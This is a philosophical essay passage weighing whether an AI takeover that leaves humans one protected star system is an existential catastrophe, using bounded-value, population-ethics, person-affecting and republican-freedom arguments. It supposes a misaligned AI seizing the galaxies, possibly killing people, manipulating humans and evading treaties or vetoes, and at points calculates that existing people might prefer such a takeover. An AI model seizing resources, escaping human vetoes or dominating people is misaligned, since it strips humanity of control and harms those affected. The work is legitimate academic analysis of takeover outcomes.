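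The mathematics doesn't determine where that point is. People tend to accept a ceiling on value because they think a common-sense utopia is already very good, and they then set the ceiling low enough to fit that belief. A ceiling chosen this way isn't independent evidence that a small share of resources is enough. An independent reason might be that good things start to repeat, so that after enough lives, friendships and works of art, another galaxy would contain nothing new. It is plausible that exact copies add little value, but it is hard to see why variety would run out with the resources of one star.

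Forethought points out that on a bounded view, even one with a low ceiling, having more resources can make up for using them badly. Suppose people use their stars only 1% as well as they could. With a thousand stars, they would still reach 99.9% of the maximum value, because a thousand stars used that badly produce as much as ten used well. With one star, they would reach 0.7%. People in a small protected domain would therefore have to run it well, whereas a larger humanity could waste nearly everything and still come close to the maximum.

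### A ceiling on the value of the whole universe

Forethought considers it most natural to apply the ceiling to the universe as a whole, and argues that the value humans add is then, in practice, roughly proportional to the resources they use. The universe extends far beyond the region humans can reach, and probably contains a vast number of other civilisations. Humanity can therefore make only a tiny difference to the total value, and over such a small range a smooth curve is almost a straight line.

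According to *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (Tarsney and Thomas, 2024), the universe is at least 154 times as large as the part humans can reach. If the other 153 parts are as full of flourishing as humanity could make its own, and value is the logarithm of the total across all 154 parts, then a 1% share secures 1.003% of the value humanity could have added, instead of 91%.

Much less activity by other civilisations is enough to make a single star's contribution negligible. If they had used only a billion stars well, anywhere and at any time, one human star would secure about three parts in 100 billion of humanity's possible contribution, while a 1% share would secure about 85%. So the argument works against a one-star domain even if aliens are rare, but against larger domains only if aliens are common, and nobody knows whether they exist.

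Putting an upper limit on the universe's total value also has strange consequences for decisions about people alive today. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, object that greatly improving hundreds of millions of lives in extreme poverty couldn't be trivial just because wonderful things once happened in remote galaxies. They also imagine a utopia whose historians can't rule out a conspiracy theory that the past was terrible. If the theory is false, the world is already near the limit, and a modest benefit to everyone alive adds almost nothing. A policy that would help only a few people, and only if the theory were true, could therefore be the better choice.

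A defender can answer that it makes sense to focus on situations where value isn't already close to its maximum. That is sensible when the people who would gain are already doing well, but less convincing when the people doing well are in another galaxy, because their happiness does nothing for the poor.

### A ceiling on humanity's contribution

Keeping a small share avoids existential catastrophe on these views only if the ceiling on value applies to the difference humanity makes, whatever happens elsewhere. Forethought's main objection to views with this kind of ceiling is that they violate stochastic dominance. Under this principle, roughly, one plan should be better than another if it gives the universe at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value and a better chance of reaching some.

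Suppose, for example, that the rest of the universe is equally likely to be empty or to contain 10 stars' worth of flourishing. Plan A adds 10 stars' worth in either case, so the universe ends up with 10 or 20. Plan B adds 21 if the rest is empty and 1 if it isn't, so the universe ends up with 21 or 11. Plan B is clearly better for the universe. But when we apply the bounded function to what humanity adds, plan A averages 99.9% and plan B only 75%.

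This is a serious fault in a theory about what makes the universe better. It may matter less for deciding what counts as an existential catastrophe, since that concept is about humanity's potential. We might judge humanity's whole history somewhat as we judge a person's life, by how well it went rather than by how much it added to the value of the universe. But someone who does this is no longer judging the outcome impartially.

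### Adding up the good and the bad

Suppose we accept a low ceiling on humanity's contribution. We still have to decide how to combine good things, such as flourishing lives, with bad ones, such as lives of misery. If *v* is the bounded function, and an outcome contains *g* units of good and *b* equally weighty units of bad, there are two ways to calculate its value:

- Separate summing: V = *v*(*g*) + *v*(−*b*)
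- Joint summing: V = *v*(*g* − *b*)

With separate summing, we apply one curve that levels off to the good and another to the bad, then add the results. With joint summing, we first subtract the bad from the good, then apply a single curve to the difference.

Forethought compares an outcome containing 10 units of good and 1 of bad with an outcome containing 5 units of good and no bad. If the bounded function above gives the value of goods and its mirror image gives the value of bads, one unit of bad is worth −0.5. With separate summing, the larger outcome is worth 0.999 − 0.5 = 0.499, less than the smaller one's 0.969. With joint summing, the larger outcome is worth *v*(9) = 0.998, more than the smaller one.

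Separate summing makes a large civilisation very vulnerable to small flaws. Forethought asks us to imagine that humanity has spread to all 10²² stars and that just one part in 10²² of what it does is bad. The same fraction of the world's wealth, which Forethought puts at $400 trillion, would be about four millionths of a cent. Yet the bad part amounts to one star's worth of misery. If one star's worth of happiness takes us halfway to the ceiling, one star's worth of misery takes us halfway to the floor, cancelling as much value as a whole common-sense utopia provides. The rest of the civilisation can't make up for this, because its goods have already reached the ceiling.

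Forethought concludes that a mostly great future is a narrow target even on this kind of bounded view. But the argument counts against large civilisations much more than small ones. If a millionth of whatever humans did turned out badly, a humanity that held every star would create 10¹⁶ stars' worth of misery, and its future would be worth about zero. People confined to one star would create only a millionth of a star's worth and keep almost the full 50%. The takeover would therefore make the human part of the future better, leaving aside what the AI does. That is a surprising conclusion to draw from so little cruelty, though supporters of separate summing could accept it as a reason for any civilisation with some cruelty to stay small.

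Forethought thinks summing good and bad separately is less implausible if there is no limit to how bad misery can be in total. If there were a limit, a small quantity of good could outweigh any amount of misery added to a world already full of it. The drawback of having no limit is that an even smaller proportion of misery is enough to ruin a large future.

Joint summing avoids giving small flaws this much weight, and it is the only kind of bounded view that Forethought considers easygoing about what counts as a great future. Its weakness is that a tiny change can determine whether a future counts as mostly great. If a million galaxies of misery exactly offset the good in other galaxies, the total is zero. Adding one common-sense utopia around a single star then makes the future mostly great. A defender can rightly say that such an exact balance would almost never occur, but the principle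 still gives the wrong answer when it does.

Joint summing can also imply that extinction is better than survival if there is no limit, or only a very high one, on how bad misery can be. In one of Forethought's illustrations, the worst feasible future is 10,000 times as bad as the best is good. Extinction would then be better than survival if the chance of the worst future were just above one in 10,000, even if the best future were otherwise almost certain. This conclusion doesn't follow if aliens would settle the galaxies left empty and probably do worse than humanity.

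### Misery in the AI's part

In the test case, any misery will be mostly in the AI's galaxies. Whether it counts against the humans depends on what we include in "the difference humanity makes". For the table, we assume that life around the one human star is entirely good, and we use the same bounded function as before.

| The AI's part of the universe | Value with separate summing | Value with joint summing |
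|---|---|---|
| We leave it out of the human record | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| We count it, and it contains nothing good or bad | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| We count it, and it contains one star's worth of misery | 0 | 0 |
| We count it, and it contains ten stars' worth of misery | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| We count it, and it is full of flourishing, with ten stars' worth of misery | 0.001 | Almost exactly 1 |

If the AI's part counts, misery in one part in 10²² of it is enough to make the test case no better than extinction. The people in the domain might never hear about that misery.

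The argument for counting what the AI does is that humans built it. A company that loses control of a chemical plant is still to blame for the spill, and an unbiased account of what humanity did to the universe would surely include the machine that took it over. The same reasoning requires us to credit humanity with the AI's good works. If the AI creates a magnificent civilisation, joint summing puts the human contribution close to the ceiling, even if humans have only their star.

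However, the people in the domain have no control over what the AI does, and those born after the takeover never had any. If the question is how well humanity does once it is confined, it seems fairer to judge people by what they do with what they have. But the test case then looks good partly because we have ignored the AI's part, which is nearly everything that happens in it. Leaving that out would be especially hard to justify if the AI were torturing minds in billions of galaxies.

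I think the answer depends on why we are asking.

We have to count the AI's part when deciding whether building the AI was a catastrophe, but not when deciding whether the people in the domain have made good use of their star.

### The price of any ceiling

Beckstead and Thomas illustrate a more general problem with an example. You are on your deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life, and the devil offers to swap it for one that gives ten years with probability 0.999. Each further swap multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Every swap looks like a good deal, but after 50,000 of them your ticket offers 10⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰ years with a probability of less than 1 in 10²¹, so you will almost certainly die that night.

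They prove that every theory of risky choices must accept one of three unwelcome results:

- Timidity: we should sometimes refuse an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk.
- Recklessness: we should give up any certain good for an arbitrarily small chance of something good enough.
- Non-transitivity: A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

Ranking prospects by expected value leads to timidity if value has a ceiling and to recklessness if it doesn't. Suppose humans have ten stars and an AI offers them the whole endowment, 10²¹ times as many, at a 0.1% risk of extinction. On the bounded function, ten stars are worth 0.99902 and the offer is worth 0.999, so they should narrowly refuse it.

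In other cases, these views are harder to accept. Suppose you can choose between two coin tosses. The first gives you ten billion happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second gives you 10⁸⁰ happy years on heads, but adds one second to the misery on tails. If ten billion happy years already brings you close enough to the ceiling, these views imply that you should prefer the first toss.

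The best reply is that theories without a ceiling on value do no better. Consider a gamble with a 1/2 chance of 2 units of value, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on forever. Its expected value is infinite, so it is better than any prize it could pay. If you held a ticket for this gamble and learned what it paid, you would always swap the prize for a new ticket, even though the two tickets were equally good to begin with. Beckstead and Thomas show that every reckless theory has some version of this problem. Given modest further assumptions, a reckless person must also prefer any chance of an infinite reward, however small, to any finite good.

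The strange results of a ceiling on value aren't enough reason to return to the linear view. For a protected domain, timidity may even be easier to accept. It seems overcautious at worst for happy people to refuse a 0.1% risk of extinction, but it seems insane for them to give up their world for a 0.001% chance of gaining the galaxies.

### Small, very happy populations

Value can also level off because of how we count people. Philosophers have proposed several alternatives to the total view, which treat a small, very happy humanity differently.

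| View | Value of a population |
|---|---|
| Average | Total wellbeing divided by the number of people |
| Critical-level | The sum of each person's wellbeing minus a fixed level *c* |
| Variable-value | Average wellbeing multiplied by a function of population size that levels off |

If we count only the humans in the domain, no view could be more favourable to the test case than the average view. A hundred billion people around one star have the same average wellbeing as equally happy people around every star, so on this view humanity loses nothing by being confined, and confinement is an improvement if life in the domain is even slightly better than life across the galaxies would have been.

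On the critical-level view, the size of the loss depends on how well people in the larger civilisation would have lived. If they would have lived as well as people in the domain, the loss is proportionally as large as on the total view, because each life above the critical level adds the same amount. But suppose the critical level *c* is 5, people in the domain have a wellbeing of 10, and people in the larger civilisation would have had a wellbeing of 4. Each life in the domain adds 5 and each life in the larger civilisation would subtract 1, so the small population is much better.

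On the variable-value view, extra people add a great deal of value when the population is small and hardly any once it is large. A hundred billion people may be enough to get most of the value, depending on the population size at which the value levels off. This view also avoids the problem of tipping scales, since adding one more star with happy inhabitants to millions of galaxies barely changes either the average or the effect of population size.

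These favourable verdicts become much less secure when we include everybody who has ever lived. Tarsney and Thomas conservatively estimate that 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals have lived since the dinosaurs died out, and that 5 × 10²⁰ vertebrates have lived in the past 500 million years. They think the average wellbeing of these animals was probably close to zero, and perhaps negative. If the domain holds a hundred billion people at a time for a billion years, and each lives for a century, it will contain 10¹⁸ lives in all. Taking the animals' average as zero, the domain's people achieve the following share of the average that an enormous humanity could approach:

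| Past animals counted | Share of the highest average achieved by one star |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Mammals, each counting as a fiftieth of a person | 99% |
| Mammals, each counting as one | 60% |
| All vertebrates, each counting as one | 0.2% |

So an average utilitarian could regard the same domain as no loss or as a near-total one, depending on how they count extinct fish. (The philosopher Shelly Kagan has suggested a fiftieth as the weight for a mouse.)

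If *Z* lives with average wellbeing *c* already exist, adding *n* lives with wellbeing *w* raises the average by *n*(*w* − *c*)/(*Z* + *n*). When *Z* is much larger than *n*, this is almost proportional to *n*, so on the average view, adding twice as many happy people does about twice as much good. Tarsney and Thomas prove that with a large enough background population, both the average view and the variable-value view rank outcomes as a critical-level view with critical level *c* would. The size required depends on the view, and for some variable-value views it could be larger than any population we have reason to expect.

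An average utilitarian could avoid this by counting only people in the future. Tarsney and Thomas reply that we then lose the simple idea of making the world better, and that people who share the same values can work against each other. In their example, Ann first chooses between one life now with a wellbeing of 0 and one life later with a wellbeing of −1. Ben then chooses between adding three later lives at 5 and adding one at 6. If Ann picks the life at 0, it is over by the time Ben chooses, so he ignores it and adds the single life at 6, which makes the average 3 from Ann's point of view. If she picks the life at −1, Ben adds the three lives at 5 to dilute it, and the average is 3.5. So Ann chooses the life at −1, although both of them would have preferred the life at 0 followed by the three at 5.

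Counting the AI's minds can reverse all of these conclusions. If its galaxies contain vast numbers of minds whose lives are barely worth living, the average is barely above zero, however happy the humans are. If those minds are happier than humans, every new human child lowers the average. If those minds are in agony, even a mildly miserable child raises the average, which many people regard as a decisive objection to the average view. If the AI counts as a single mind, it hardly affects the average.

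## Person-affecting views: what the people who exist would lose

All the views so far can rank one outcome below another even when nobody is worse off in it. On the total view, for example, empty galaxies are a loss because of the people who would have lived there. Many of us find this odd, because those people will never exist and it is hard to say who has lost out.

### Making people happy, or making happy people

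Narveson (1967), in *Utilitarianism and New Generations*, turned this reaction into an argument. Critics had claimed that utilitarians must have as many happy children as they can. Narveson replied that every duty must arise on somebody's account, and that being born doesn't make children happier, since they had no earlier state to improve on. He imagines a country called Fervia, whose king announces that the Fervians' general happiness will soon rise because a city of very happy Martians is about to join them. The average does go up, but no existing Fervian is any happier. By the same reasoning, losing the galaxies would prevent many happy people from existing, but it wouldn't make anyone who already exists less happy.

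Narveson's slogan, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem*, is that we favour making people happy but are neutral about making happy people. He did accept a duty not to have a child who would be miserable, because the child would then exist and suffer.

Parfit called principles of this kind "person-affecting" in *On Doing the Best for Our Children* (1976), and he was still arguing against them in *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles* (2017). The later paper states the strictest version, that one of two outcomes cannot be worse if it would be worse for no one. It opens with a case that resembles a protected domain. Everyone chooses to live for a thousand years by a method that leaves them unable to have children, and human history ends when they die. On the strict principle, this is no worse than a future in which their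 successors flourish for a billion years. Parfit thought this conclusion deeply mistaken, though not obviously so. Anyone who accepts it should find the test case easier to accept, because people there can still have children.

### Whose losses count

Thornley's *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views* distinguishes several versions of these views. Presentists count only people alive now, while necessitarians count only people who will exist whichever option we choose. The two differ in a case from Parfit's 1976 essay, in which a woman who plans to conceive in a few months can take a treatment now that would prevent her child from having a handicap. If she will conceive the same child either way, necessitarians count that child's interests and presentists don't.

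On Earth, an AI takeover would change which children are born. Each of us came from one particular egg and sperm, and a slightly different moment of conception would probably have produced a sibling instead. A takeover would disturb nearly everybody's life, so within about a year most newborns would be people who would not otherwise have existed. The people who will exist either way are therefore almost all alive now or already conceived.

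Person-affecting views face the non-identity problem here. Suppose the AI treats the present generation very well but gives each later generation less energy and freedom, until people have little of either. As long as these later people's lives are still worth living, the takeover is not worse for any of them, because without it they would never have been born. On a person-affecting view, each new restriction is objectionable when it is imposed, because it harms people alive at the time. But the view gives no reason, in advance, to prefer a future in which different people would have lived much better.

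"Wide" person-affecting views are less strict. They pair people in one outcome with different people in the other, and compare how well off the two people in each pair are. If we paired everyone who would ever live in the domain with somebody from a humanity that held every star, lower quality of life in the domain would count as a loss, but the absence of the unpaired trillions would not. Asymmetric views, such as Narveson's, are also less strict. They count extra lives only if those lives are miserable, so suffering minds in the AI's galaxies can make the outcome worse, but happy ones can't make it better.

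The people who will exist anyway may also include aliens. *Person affecting views may be dominated*, a 2019 blog post, points out that we cannot alter who is born in a distant galaxy until some influence from Earth reaches it. If some aliens live very long lives, vast numbers of them could already be alive when the AI's probes arrive. A necessitarian would have to count whatever the AI did to them, whereas a presentist could ignore any who were not alive today.

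### Worse than what?

If we leave aliens out, the argument that the test case is no catastrophe is that nobody is worse off. The trillions of people who would never be born lose nothing by not existing, and people already alive can have long and excellent lives on one star's resources.

Whether that last step holds depends on what we compare the domain with. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, assumes that the average person alive today has about 40 years left. He puts life expectancy at around 1,400 years if medicine kept everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. The Sun's resources alone would be enough to support lives of that length.

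The last column of the table uses his middle rate of time preference, 3% a year, at which a year of life counts half as much if it comes 23 years later.

| Outcome for a person alive today | Expected years left | The same, discounted at 3% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies in the takeover | 0 | 0 |
| Life continues as it is now | 40 | 18.2 |
| A protected domain with Bostrom's medicine | 1,400 | 32.6 |
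| Humanity keeps everything and nobody ever dies | No limit | 33.3 |

The domain is far better for existing people than extinction or life as it is now. Compared with the outcome in the last row, it is a loss of about 2% if people discount their own distant future, and a vast loss if they don't.

Thornley describes harm-minimisation views, a kind of person-affecting view that measures a harm by how far someone's wellbeing falls short of what it could have been. On these views, if humanity could have kept the galaxies, and they would have made living people much better off, the AI has harmed all eight billion of them, however contented they are.

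But existing people benefit from that better future only if it arrives while they are alive. Nesov, who expects humanity to keep only a small share of cosmic resources, has argued that people could wait a thousand years before building superintelligence and still claim almost the whole endowment. By Ord's figures, they would lose only about three thousand galaxies. Unless cryonics works or medicine improves enormously without superintelligence, everyone now alive would be dead by then. On a person-affecting view, this slow, careful approach is therefore worth very little to existing people, who might do better in a protected domain. The domain would be a large loss to them only if the alternative were a safe superintelligence within their lifetimes.

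### Two and a half galaxies each

If humanity kept 20 billion galaxies and shared them equally among the eight billion people now alive, each person would get about two and a half galaxies, with more than a trillion stars in total. Armstrong and Sandberg's lower count would give each person half a galaxy. In the test case, each person would get one eight-billionth of the Sun.

It isn't clear that having the galaxies would make anyone better off. Bostrom noted in *Astronomical Waste* that Bill Gates doesn't seem dramatically happier than many people of modest means. But he also suggested that advanced technology could turn resources into wellbeing in new ways, by expanding people's minds and extending their subjective lifespans. If those benefits don't taper off, access to the galaxies would be astronomically valuable to people already alive.

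His own estimates are 10⁴² operations per second for the computing power available from one star and 10¹⁷ or less for a human brain. An equal share of one star would therefore give each living person about 10¹⁵ times the power of their present brain. The galaxies would multiply this by another 10²², but one mind could hardly use them all at once. The Milky Way is about 100,000 light years across, so a signal would take about 100,000 years to cross a mind spread over the whole of it. Distant galaxies would mostly be useful to a single person as fuel for later or as room for copies of themselves.

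How much existing people would lose depends partly on whether copies of them would still be them. If someone's mind splits in two and both halves continue the original person, both arguably belong to the group whose interests count. Existing people could then fill the galaxies with themselves, and the AI would be taking that future from them. If splitting ends the original person's life, existing people have no such future to lose. Thornley argues that, because of such cases, person-affecting views either face problems much like the total view's, such as demands for huge sacrifices on behalf of vast numbers of copies, or stop being person-affecting in spirit.

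If people are not copied, the loss depends on how a person's wellbeing rises with resources. An equal share of the Sun's light is about 44 doublings above the 2.3 kilowatts that the average person uses today, and an equal share of all the starlight in the cosmic endowment is about 66 doublings above that.

| How one person's wellbeing rises with resources | Share of the possible benefit that the domain provides |
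|---|---|
| In direct proportion | 10⁻²⁰ |
| Each doubling multiplies it by 1.67 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Each doubling adds the same amount | 40% of the gain over today |
| It stops rising after a long, healthy life | 100% |

The second row uses a curve that Bostrom applies to years of life, with a typical parameter value from health economics, and assumes that years rise in proportion to resources. Few people would toss a coin between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying at once, so there is good evidence that extra years are worth less than the first ones. But the curve has no upper limit, and when resources differ by a factor of 10²⁰, it still makes the domain nearly worthless compared with the galaxies. Nobody has evidence about human wellbeing on anything like that scale.

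Bostrom also discusses a "full cup" view, on which life beyond about seventy adds little. If this view were right, existing people would lose almost nothing by being left with only one star. He rejects it, arguing that old age seems unappealing because of illness and loneliness, which better medicine and company could relieve. He cites a study of hospital patients over 80, more than two thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

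Anyone who thinks existing people would gain enormously from a protected domain but lose nothing by missing the galaxies has the awkward task of saying roughly when extra years of life stop being valuable. On their view, those years must stay valuable long after age seventy but lose their value at some later point. A life of ten thousand years might be enough, but it is hard to judge without having lived that long.

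### What a fixed stock of matter rules out

Nesov objects to a protected domain because even perfect technology can't add to its resources. A given amount of matter supports only so much computation, so people in the domain could never grow to match the strongest AIs. The matter will also run out, since in the very distant future black holes will evaporate and protons may decay, and a civilisation with a tiny stock will have to shrink or end sooner than one with a large one.

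The second limit is too remote to matter to people who want ordinary lives. Ord says that feeding matter into a black hole could release 5.7% of its mass as energy. If they gradually did this with the Sun's matter and captured that energy, they would have about 10⁴⁶ joules. That would last about 10²⁵ years at humanity's present rate of use, roughly a million billion times the current age of the universe.

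Children are a more immediate problem, and wanting them is a very common wish. If nobody died and every couple had two children each century, today's population would pass the hundred billion of the common-sense utopia in less than four hundred years. Once the domain was full, a couple who lived for 1,400 years could have only about two children. The galaxies would only delay this limit, because steady growth soon exhausts any finite domain.

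Nesov's argument is much stronger for people who want to keep growing. Their energy use would have to double 110 times from today's level to reach an equal share of the endowment, and the domain allows only 44 of those doublings. Their neighbours could give up what they didn't need, but even taking the entire Sun would give one person only 33 more. Such people might be rare today, but they could become common over thousands of years of good health, since what someone wants at forty is a poor guide to what they will want at ten thousand.

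This limit harms a person only if they would otherwise have grown beyond it. If Nesov is right that humanity has only a 2% chance of getting a significant part of the endowment, people in the domain lose growth they were unlikely to have anyway. Someone who valued resources in direct proportion to their quantity would still mind a great deal, because a 2% chance of two and a half galaxies has an expected value of 25 billion stars.

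### When some people die

Everyone survives in the test case, and on person-affecting views that matters more than how many stars they keep. Under the strict principle, an outcome can't be worse unless it is worse for someone. If the AI kills even one person who would otherwise have lived, we can no longer use the principle to show that the takeover is harmless.

If takeover killed half of humanity, which is Greenblatt's guess for the expected toll, four billion people would die. Person-affecting views count those deaths in full. Someone who adds up years of life could still favour the takeover over life as it is now, because the dead would lose about 160 billion years and the survivors would gain more than 5 trillion. But person-affecting views don't require us to add up gains and losses, and many people will think that longer lives for some can't make up for killing the others.

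The AI might also kill everyone and later rebuild a human population from its records. That would be as bad as extinction for everyone alive today, even though humanity's potential could be almost the same as in the test case, since the rebuilt population would have the same star and prospects.

### Bostrom on existing people

Bostrom's 2026 paper considers how soon existing people should want superintelligence for their own sake. In its simplest model, they either launch it immediately or never build it, and launching carries a probability *x* that everyone dies. Launching raises their life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years is greater than 40 years, which is true at any risk below 97%. With the discounted years from the first table, the threshold falls to about 44%.

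These thresholds apply to the probability of extinction. In his conclusions, Bostrom adds that the highest tolerable probability of misaligned superintelligence could be higher, "plausibly as high as 100%", because humans might well survive it. If takeover is certain and kills half of humanity, but the survivors get 1,400 years each, life expectancy is 700 years, far more than the 40 years of ordinary life. With the 3% discount, the takeover is worth 16.3 years and ordinary life is worth 18.2, so people should refuse the takeover. They should accept it if life in the domain were twice as good as life today.

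Survival in a domain also affects how long people should wait. In Bostrom's model, safety research cuts the risk by a constant proportion each year, and people do best to launch when the risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

Here *m*₀ is the annual death rate now (1/40), *m*₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and *r* is the rate at which the risk declines. If the risk of extinction starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the threshold is 32%, and they should wait about nine years. Suppose the 50% is instead the chance of a takeover that kills half of humanity and leaves the survivors a domain with the same medicine. The expected fraction killed is then 25%, which is below the threshold, so they should launch at once.

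If nobody died in the takeover, existing people would have no reason to wait under the model. A successful launch in the model means long and healthy lives, and the test case provides those. Bostrom puts deaths at 170,000 a day, or 62 million a year. If superintelligence could have prevented them, waiting a year to avoid a bloodless takeover would save no lives and lose 62 million. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* (2026), an essay that also gives priority to people alive today, a year's delay is acceptable if it cuts the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but a decade's delay to cut it by one is not. Neither delay would make sense if people stood to lose only the galaxies.

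Bostrom's models leave out the main ways galaxies could benefit people alive today. He sets aside what he calls arcane considerations, including digital minds, and his 1,400-year figure excludes uploading. So although the paper shows that these people could do well with a small share of cosmic resources, it doesn't show that they would lose little by missing out on a large one.

He also says that the paper doesn't by itself support any policy, and in a LessWrong discussion of it he declined to endorse the person-affecting stance as his all-things-considered view. He compared it to one caucus in a "moral parliament", a way of making decisions that gives weight to several moral views. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, still reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Another critic complained that the models omit fates worse than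 death, such as inescapable servitude. The test case excludes these by assumption, but anyone deciding whether to risk a real takeover would have to consider them.

The objection most relevant to a small share is that existing people care about more than their own years of healthy life. They also want their children to be happy and humanity to have a future. If wellbeing includes getting what one wants, a takeover could harm people alive today by defeating those wishes, even if they live for centuries in comfort.

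Participants in the discussion disagreed about how strong such wishes are. One pointed to falling birth rates and the weak response to climate change as signs that most people care mainly about those already alive. Another replied that governments plan climate policy decades ahead and expect nuclear waste to stay contained for hundreds of years. Bostrom answered that governments spend much less on this than on amenities for the current population, and leave their successors large debts. Even this long-term planning suggests a concern for only the next few centuries on Earth, which people in the test case could satisfy without owning another star.

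## Self-determination views: the loss of control over the future

Some people would turn down a comfortable life in which someone else made all their decisions, even if they trusted that person to decide well. Self-determination views apply the same idea to whole peoples. On these views, a takeover can be a grave loss even if everyone in the protected domain lives longer and better than before.

In November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, as Constantin reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Their OpenAI statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, also lists individual agency and freedom among the things to preserve.

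### Closure and shaping

Nesov distinguishes two ways humanity could lose control over the future. An AI could put the stars permanently out of reach but let human civilisation develop in its own direction. Or it could mould that civilisation to its own taste and manipulate the people in it. We can call the first loss "closure" and the second "shaping".

The test case involves closure without shaping, because people there govern themselves. The reverse could happen if an AI let humans settle every galaxy but quietly chose what they believed and wanted. They would keep 100% of cosmic resources, but on a self-determination view they might have lost more than people who kept one star and decided for themselves what to believe and want.

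People in the domain might find it hard to tell whether the AI was shaping them. Suppose hardly anyone cares about space after a thousand years. Their culture might have changed on its own, or the AI might have nudged it, perhaps just by choosing which inventions to share. Even honest help has some influence, since a medicine that lets people live for centuries will change what they think about marriage, work and children. Shaping is therefore a matter of degree, and to avoid it, the AI would have to stay away or give only help that people had asked for and understood.

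### Freedom and the kindly master

Closure may also be worse than it looks, because an AI strong enough to close off the stars could probably start shaping people at any time. The philosopher Philip Pettit's theory of freedom, which comes from the republican tradition named after the Roman republic, explains why this power might matter even if the AI never uses it.

Isaiah Berlin compared a free choice to a set of open doors. In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, Pettit (2024) adds that there must also be no doorkeeper who could shut them, because otherwise you get through only with the doorkeeper's permission. In the traditional example, a slave whose kindly master never interferes is still unfree, because the master could interfere.

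In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) defines domination as another agent's power to interfere in your choices at will, or more or less at will. Interference includes removing an option, penalizing it, deceiving you about it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. Domination is weaker when interference is difficult or risky. A free person needs enough security in the basic liberties, such as speech, movement and association, to look others in the eye without good reason for fear or deference, but doesn't need protection from every possible intrusion.

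On this account, people can be unfree without knowing it. Pettit gives the example of someone who learns only afterwards that another person had such power over them. People in the domain could therefore be unfree even if they had forgotten the AI existed. They also couldn't free themselves by ceasing to want the stars. Berlin pointed out that if freedom meant only getting what you want, a prisoner could become free by learning to like prison.

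### Applying the test to a protected domain

Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies Pettit's theory to a superintelligence that means well. He argues that it would make us its pets, and that the pets of kind owners are still pets. Sparrow has in mind an AI that rules people or lives alongside them. Extending his argument to an AI that leaves people alone in a protected domain gives the following:

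1. People are unfree if another agent could interfere at will in their basic liberties.
2. The AI could interfere in the basic liberties of everyone in the domain.
3. Nothing except the AI's own will prevents it from doing so.
4. So everyone in the domain is unfree, however well they live.

Some philosophers would dispute the first premise, or at least its importance. Pettit's paper discusses a rival view from Niko Kolodny, who thinks the more serious wrong is subordination, or having a lower rank than another person. On his view, subordination requires real relationships between individual human beings, and the stronger party can end it by refusing to use or endorse their power. An AI isn't a human being, and in the test case it may never speak to anyone, so Kolodny's view gives much less reason to object to the domain. He does accept that being subject to an alien power may be bad in its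 own way.

Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies to Sparrow that the same reasoning would make us hope God doesn't exist, because even a perfectly good God could interfere in anyone's life and nobody could overthrow him. Luck suggests we shouldn't want complete freedom. He imagines a decadent future humanity that decides to strike first at any alien civilisation that has a superintelligence or is close to building one. He thinks we should prefer an AI that could stop the attack to one that couldn't.

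Luck shows that being unfree can sometimes be worth accepting, but not that people under a benevolent power are free. His argument also depends on the AI leaving people as free as possible and intervening only when that is right, and he isn't confident that even a friendly AI would do this. An AI that has seized the universe without asking seems less likely to, although it might claim that it was protecting the other galaxies from us.

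The second premise is hard to deny if humanity keeps only one star. An AI with the resources of 10²² stars could dim the Sun, block communications or feed people false information without invading. Even if its takeover only closed off the other stars, it could still interfere with every liberty people have at home.

People in the domain could most hope to change the third premise. An AI might have motives for keeping its word, such as regard for humans or a reward from elsewhere. But if only those motives restrain it, people depend on its will just as a slave depends on his master's.

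### Whether any guarantee would be enough

Sparrow considers an AI that is guaranteed never to want to harm us. He argues that we would still be unfree, because the AI could harm us if it wanted to. He thinks we would be free only if the AI couldn't act against our interests, and he doubts that anything with such fixed desires would count as an agent. Luck answers that most of us are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, and we are still agents.

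Luck is persuasive on this point, and an AI that could never want to interfere might not have the power to interfere "at will". But the people in the domain didn't design the AI's motives and can't inspect or repair them. If the AI can rewrite itself, its motives stay fixed only as long as it doesn't change them.

A similar problem arises between countries of unequal strength. Wood (2015), in *Republican International Relations*, argues that domination between them could end only if they had roughly equal power or a common authority over them. A league of well-meaning nations wouldn't be enough if members could leave at will, because nothing would force the strong ones to keep behaving well. A treaty between an all-powerful AI and the people in the domain would have the same weakness.

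| Possible guarantee | How it might help | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| A treaty | It makes clear what the AI may not do | Nobody can enforce it |
| Motives that the AI can't change | The AI never wants to interfere | People can't check or repair them |
| A stronger third party | It can punish the AI for interfering | People now depend on the third party |
| A human veto over the AI's actions | People can stop the AI | The AI may find a way round it |
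| Defences around the domain | Interference becomes expensive | The AI can still deceive people, or build stronger weapons |

*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) explains why a legal power to overrule a superintelligence might be worthless if people can't use it in practice. Independent central banks are acceptable partly because legislators can change a bank's mandate, and occasionally do. People can reform a bad institution that dominates them, but there may be no institution to reform if the domination comes from a gap in ability.

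Defences look more promising. Wood discusses an old proposal to give every country immovable fortresses, so that it can protect itself but not attack others. He rejects this for countries on Earth because they would still be open to cyberattack and economic pressure. A self-sufficient star system would be less vulnerable to economic pressure, and Forethought suggests that star systems may be easier to defend than to attack. If conquering the Sun would use up more resources than the Sun is worth to the AI, people have some of what Pettit called "antipower", which *Digital Domination* (2025) uses to mean the ability to exercise power in return over whoever governs your life.

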